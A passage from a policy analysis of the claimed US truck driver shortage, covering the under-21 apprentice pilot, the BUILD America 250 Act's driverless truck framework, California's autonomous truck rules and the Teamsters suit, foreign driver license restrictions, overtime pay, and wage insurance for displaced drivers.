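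Opponents fear that younger drivers will crash more, but the pilot was much too small to show whether they do. Large trucks are in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes for every 100 million miles they travel. If all 76 apprentices had driven 100,000 miles each, we would expect 0.13 fatal crashes. Even at three times the usual rate, they would probably have had none. FMCSA told Congress in May 2026 that it had observed no harm to safety in fiscal 2023 and 2024, but we would expect that whether or not younger drivers are more dangerous. Its full safety report was due in March, but the agency had not published it by September.

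According to FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers*, ATA has asked for a five-year exemption to let carriers from the pilot keep training drivers under 21. Truckload carriers and driving schools support the request. Several road-safety groups oppose it, and the owner-operators' association objects that the pilot did nothing for recruitment or retention. Trucking Dive reported that apprentices who had finished their training could get an exemption lasting until they turned 21.

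The case for training adults is stronger than it was before 2025, because higher wages cannot bring back the drivers who have lost their licenses. If the government wanted 80,000 more drivers and each course cost $6,000, it would spend $480 million if everyone stayed. If 40 percent left trucking within a year, it would have to train about 133,000 people, at a cost of about $800 million. Paying part of each grant only after the driver had worked in trucking for a year, with any carrier, would give schools a reason to pick recruits who are likely to stay.

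### The federal bill on driverless trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act would renew federal spending on roads and transit for five years and set the first national rules for driverless trucks. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, by Holland & Knight lawyers Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), summarizes the bill's terms. Despite the title, the full House has not voted on the bill.

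The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard. Each manufacturer would then certify that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver, and support that claim with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence about the truck's equipment, software and limits. Remote staff would have to hold commercial licenses and work in the United States. Trucks carrying hazardous materials would still need a person aboard. The bill also offers grants to train drivers and mechanics, including for work with automated trucks.

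The best argument for the bill is that a truck crossing several states should face one safety standard. Rep. Vince Fong of California wrote much of the framework. His office's release, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), counts 35 states that allow some testing or use of driverless trucks and criticizes conflicting rules elsewhere. AVIA, the developers' lobby, adds in a letter to the committee that the trucks would lower costs for shippers and consumers.

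Vince Fong's office also justifies the framework by citing a shortage of 80,000 drivers that it says will double by 2030. ATA published that forecast in 2021 and had stopped defending its numbers about six months before the committee voted. The bill can be justified without the forecast, since a truck that is safer than a human driver deserves approval even when drivers are plentiful, and a shortage wouldn't make a dangerous truck more acceptable.

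A more serious objection is that regulators would have to judge a manufacturer's own argument for its truck's safety, whereas ordinary vehicle standards set specific tests that a product passes or fails. The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* raises this problem but notes that the approach suits a technology that changes quickly. The bill would also normally give the maker of a driverless truck the legal duties of a driver, so a maker with a weak safety case could face costly lawsuits.

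Vince Fong's office, which supports the bill, describes a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers", but the law firm Sidley reads the bill more narrowly. In Sidley's reading, it would extend the department's existing power to strike down state truck-safety rules that are stricter than the federal ones. The department can use that power only after formally finding that a state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. It has rarely used the power, so a state that required a human in the cab might keep its law for years.

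The bill is unlikely to pass this year. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026), who wants Congress to abandon the bill, wrote in early November that the House had fewer than 20 working days left. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee from January, wants to use this bill as the starting point for a new one. An extension keeps current highway programs running only until December 11, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026).

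The U.S. Department of Transportation can change many of its own rules without Congress. In September it published a strategy for automated vehicles that promises safety standards, fewer regulatory barriers and easier travel between states, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is not binding, and it leaves licensing and traffic law to the states. FMCSA had planned to propose operating rules for driverless trucks in August but had not done so when the strategy came out. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, found few details behind the strategy's pledge to work on job changes.

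### California and the human in the cab

California was the last state to ban heavy driverless vehicles. It lifted the ban in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Before it can apply to haul freight commercially, a developer must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 500,000 without one. Ten trucks averaging 100,000 miles a year would need six months for each phase. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive permits, according to Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026).

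The Teamsters have asked a court to stop California from enforcing its self-driving truck rules, DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The case is more about what the state had to study first than about whether driverless trucks are a good idea. California requires a full economic assessment of any major regulation. The union argues that the rules are major because developers would invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the state, according to the Missoula Current. The union says in the lawsuit that about 400,000 jobs are at risk, including those of the self-employed, according to Bonk (2026) in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

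Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), calls the suit obstruction by a union that used to adapt to new technology. Blocking the tests would delay any safety benefit. But the study the union wants would be useful whether or not the shortage is real, and the state could do it while testing continued. Based on 18 interviews with experts from industry, labor and government, the University of California policy brief *Autonomous Trucks at a Crossroads* concludes that people will have lasting roles in trucking. That conclusion doesn't establish how many people will have those roles or what they will be paid.

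The Teamsters' larger demand is a licensed human operator in every truck. In 2023 and 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills that would have required one, but he leaves office in January. A person in the cab can deal with a burst tire, a shifted load or a police officer, and can take over if the software fails. In Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026), a truck driver argues for keeping people aboard. The rule would also protect jobs directly, without anyone having to forecast how many are at risk.

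The cost of requiring a human operator depends on how the law treats the operator's time. The federal bill would count time that remote and backup drivers spend monitoring a truck as driving time. A truck with one operator could then run only 11 hours a day instead of about 20. The carrier would pay for both the software and the driver, and the driver would still be away from home. If the driver shortage is real, the rule would also keep automated trucks parked because carriers couldn't find enough people to sit in them.

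A temporary requirement is easier to defend. A state could require an operator for each truck model until that model had completed a set number of miles without a serious failure. The operator would be there to manage risk, and separate policies would protect drivers' incomes.

### Removing foreign drivers while promoting automation

The government is taking licenses from foreign drivers while members of Congress cite a shortage to support driverless trucks. In August 2025 the State Department also stopped issuing work visas to truck drivers. If lawmakers only wanted more drivers, they would start by keeping the ones who already had licenses.

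Officials say the restrictions are needed for safety because states can check an American's driving history but usually cannot check how someone drove abroad. Federal auditors also found that California had improperly issued more than a quarter of the licenses they sampled, for instance by letting a license remain valid after its holder's work permit expired. The English requirement is also meant to improve safety, since drivers need to read road signs and talk to the police. In August 2026 the Department of Transportation, which oversees FMCSA, listed "cracking down on dangerous truck drivers" among its ways to make roads safer.

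The evidence for the license rule is weak. When a federal appeals court suspended the first version in November 2025, it noted that the affected drivers held about 5 percent of commercial licenses but were involved in about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. The 0.2 percent figure is probably too low, because it counts only the handful of crashes that officials had identified. But the true figure would have to be 25 times as high to match the drivers' share of licenses. FMCSA conceded that it lacked good evidence of a link between a driver's country and safety.

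Missing driving records and the fatal crashes are still serious concerns. But a state could cancel improperly issued licenses without disqualifying people who obtained theirs correctly, many of whom have driven in the United States for years and have records here. For newcomers, the government could follow the under-21 pilot, which let 18-year-olds with almost no driving record cross state lines after 400 supervised hours. It could require the same of experienced drivers from abroad.

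The two policies are consistent if the drivers are unsafe. But then the scarcity in 2026 partly results from the safety policy, and officials could ease it by changing the rule. The scarcity should not count as evidence that Americans won't drive trucks.

### Paying for drivers' time

A 1938 federal law gives most workers time-and-a-half pay after 40 hours a week but exempts most interstate truck drivers. Members of both parties have introduced the Guaranteeing Overtime for Truckers Act, which would end the exemption.

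By law, a driver paid by the mile would normally receive an extra half of their average hourly pay for the week for each hour beyond 40. The typical driver in the earlier example earned $1,400 for 63.5 hours, or $22.05 an hour. Overtime would add $11.02 for each of 23.5 hours, or $259 a week. This 18.5 percent raise is larger than the one truckload carriers would have to offer, by the rough estimate, to attract 60,000 more drivers.

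ATA opposes the bill and says it would upset a system of mileage pay that gives drivers good incomes. Carriers could also cancel the raise by cutting the mileage rate from 58.5 cents to about 49, so that the same week's work would again pay $1,400. This would be hard while drivers were scarce and easy in a slump.

The overtime rule would do little to reduce waiting. Each additional unpaid hour at a warehouse adds overtime pay but lowers the driver's average hourly rate, which partly offsets the increase. In the example, the hour would cost the carrier about $7. Requiring carriers to pay drivers $22 for each hour of waiting would give carriers about three times the financial incentive to avoid slow warehouses or charge them for delays. Carriers that could not recover the money from customers would lose money at first, so the rule might work better if warehouses had to pay instead.

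More truck parking is a less controversial improvement. Drivers who can't count on finding a space have to stop early and lose paid miles. FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) lists more than $300 million in grants for truck parking since April 2025.

Action against unsafe carriers can also raise pay, because a firm that ignores the limits on working hours can undercut one that obeys them. Drivers from closed carriers can move to safer firms, which weakens the objection that closures remove trucks when freight is tight. Enforcement has been patchy. Lockridge's magazine reported in September that an unstable new computer system had led FMCSA to pause enforcement of a rule that makes carriers update their registration every two years.

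### Notice and income for drivers who lose work

Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A truckload carrier might never have to give notice, because its turnover is high enough that it can shrink just by not replacing drivers who leave.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would come closer to measuring this kind of loss. Large employers would report every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. The reports would cost little to produce, but each employer would decide which layoffs and unfilled posts to attribute to AI. A carrier that automated a vacant route, for instance, could report that it had replaced nobody. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes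 before then.

Wage insurance suits a displaced driver in his late fifties better than the usual promise of retraining, because he may gain little from a new trade. Until 2022, a federal program for workers hurt by foreign trade paid people aged 50 and over half the difference between their old pay and their new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned more in total, and the program appears to have paid for itself.

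A driver who went from a job paying $1,400 a week to a local one paying $980 would get $210 a week and reach the limit in about 11 months. Under the old rules he would not have qualified, because they covered only new jobs paying less than $50,000 a year and his would pay $50,960.

A charge on driverless miles could fund such payments and give drivers a share of the savings. If each truck displaced two drivers, paying them $10,000 each would cost $20,000, or 10 cents a mile for one year on a truck that covers 200,000 miles. That is 5 percent of the $2 a mile Aurora aims to charge. The charge would slow adoption a little. It would also fall on trucks that displaced nobody, but a government could address this by refunding whatever drivers did not claim.

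### The cost of each mistake

| | Acting on a false shortage | Dismissing a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Public money trains people for jobs that drivers keep leaving, and machines do work that people would have done for better pay | Freight arrives late or costs more, and carriers push the drivers they have |
| Who bears most of it | Drivers and taxpayers | Shippers and consumers |
| Early warning | Trainees soon leave, and relative pay stays flat | Posts stay open for months while relative pay rises |
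| How fast policy can recover | Grants can stop at once, but drivers who left the trade may not return | New drivers need weeks or months, but driverless trucks need years of testing |

How sure a government should be that the shortage is real before it acts depends on the measure. Suppose a training program costs $800 million and would save shippers $2 billion if the shortage were real, but nothing if it were not. The program is worth its cost if the chance of a real shortage is above 40 percent. Allowing driverless trucks onto the road is harder to reverse, since carriers will have spent heavily on them, but the case for it can rest on safety and cost instead of a shortage.

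If there is a 40 percent chance that the shortage is real, the government should be indifferent between running the program and not running it. If it could learn the truth first, it would spend the money only when the shortage was real and gain $1.2 billion in those cases. Learning the truth would therefore be worth $480 million on average, far more than a survey of carriers would cost.

### Measures that help under either diagnosis

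To test whether the shortage is real, a survey should ask carriers how many driving jobs were open, at what pay and for how long, and whether each idle truck lacked a driver or a load. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already surveys employers about job openings and could add these questions for trucking. Small carriers would find the questions a burden, so the Bureau could limit how often it surveys them.

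Pay records would show whether a vacant job was worth taking. Trucks already carry electronic logs of drivers' hours, and a statistical agency could match these with payroll data under the confidentiality rules it applies to other business records. It would have to allow for drivers who log waiting time as rest to save their legal hours for driving. Carriers with driverless trucks could report their driverless miles on each route and the number of beginners they hire. Unlike a count of jobs lost to AI, these figures do not depend on a company's opinion about why jobs were lost.

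Shorter waits at warehouses would also help whether or not the shortage is real. They would free up trucks and drivers if drivers are scarce, and raise drivers' hourly pay if the problem is the job itself.

A state can wait for evidence of job losses before helping displaced drivers if it sets the rules beforehand. It could offer wage insurance once the number of heavy-truck drivers in a region had fallen by 5 percent in a year while freight held steady. An ordinary recession would not trigger the payments, because freight would fall too. The payments should depend on a drop in earnings rather than a layoff, so that they reach drivers who quit one carrier and could not find a driving job at another. If no such losses occurred, the state would pay almost nothing. Aurora's planned 200 trucks, which would do the work of 400 drivers, could trigger the payments alone only in a region with 8,000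 drivers or fewer.
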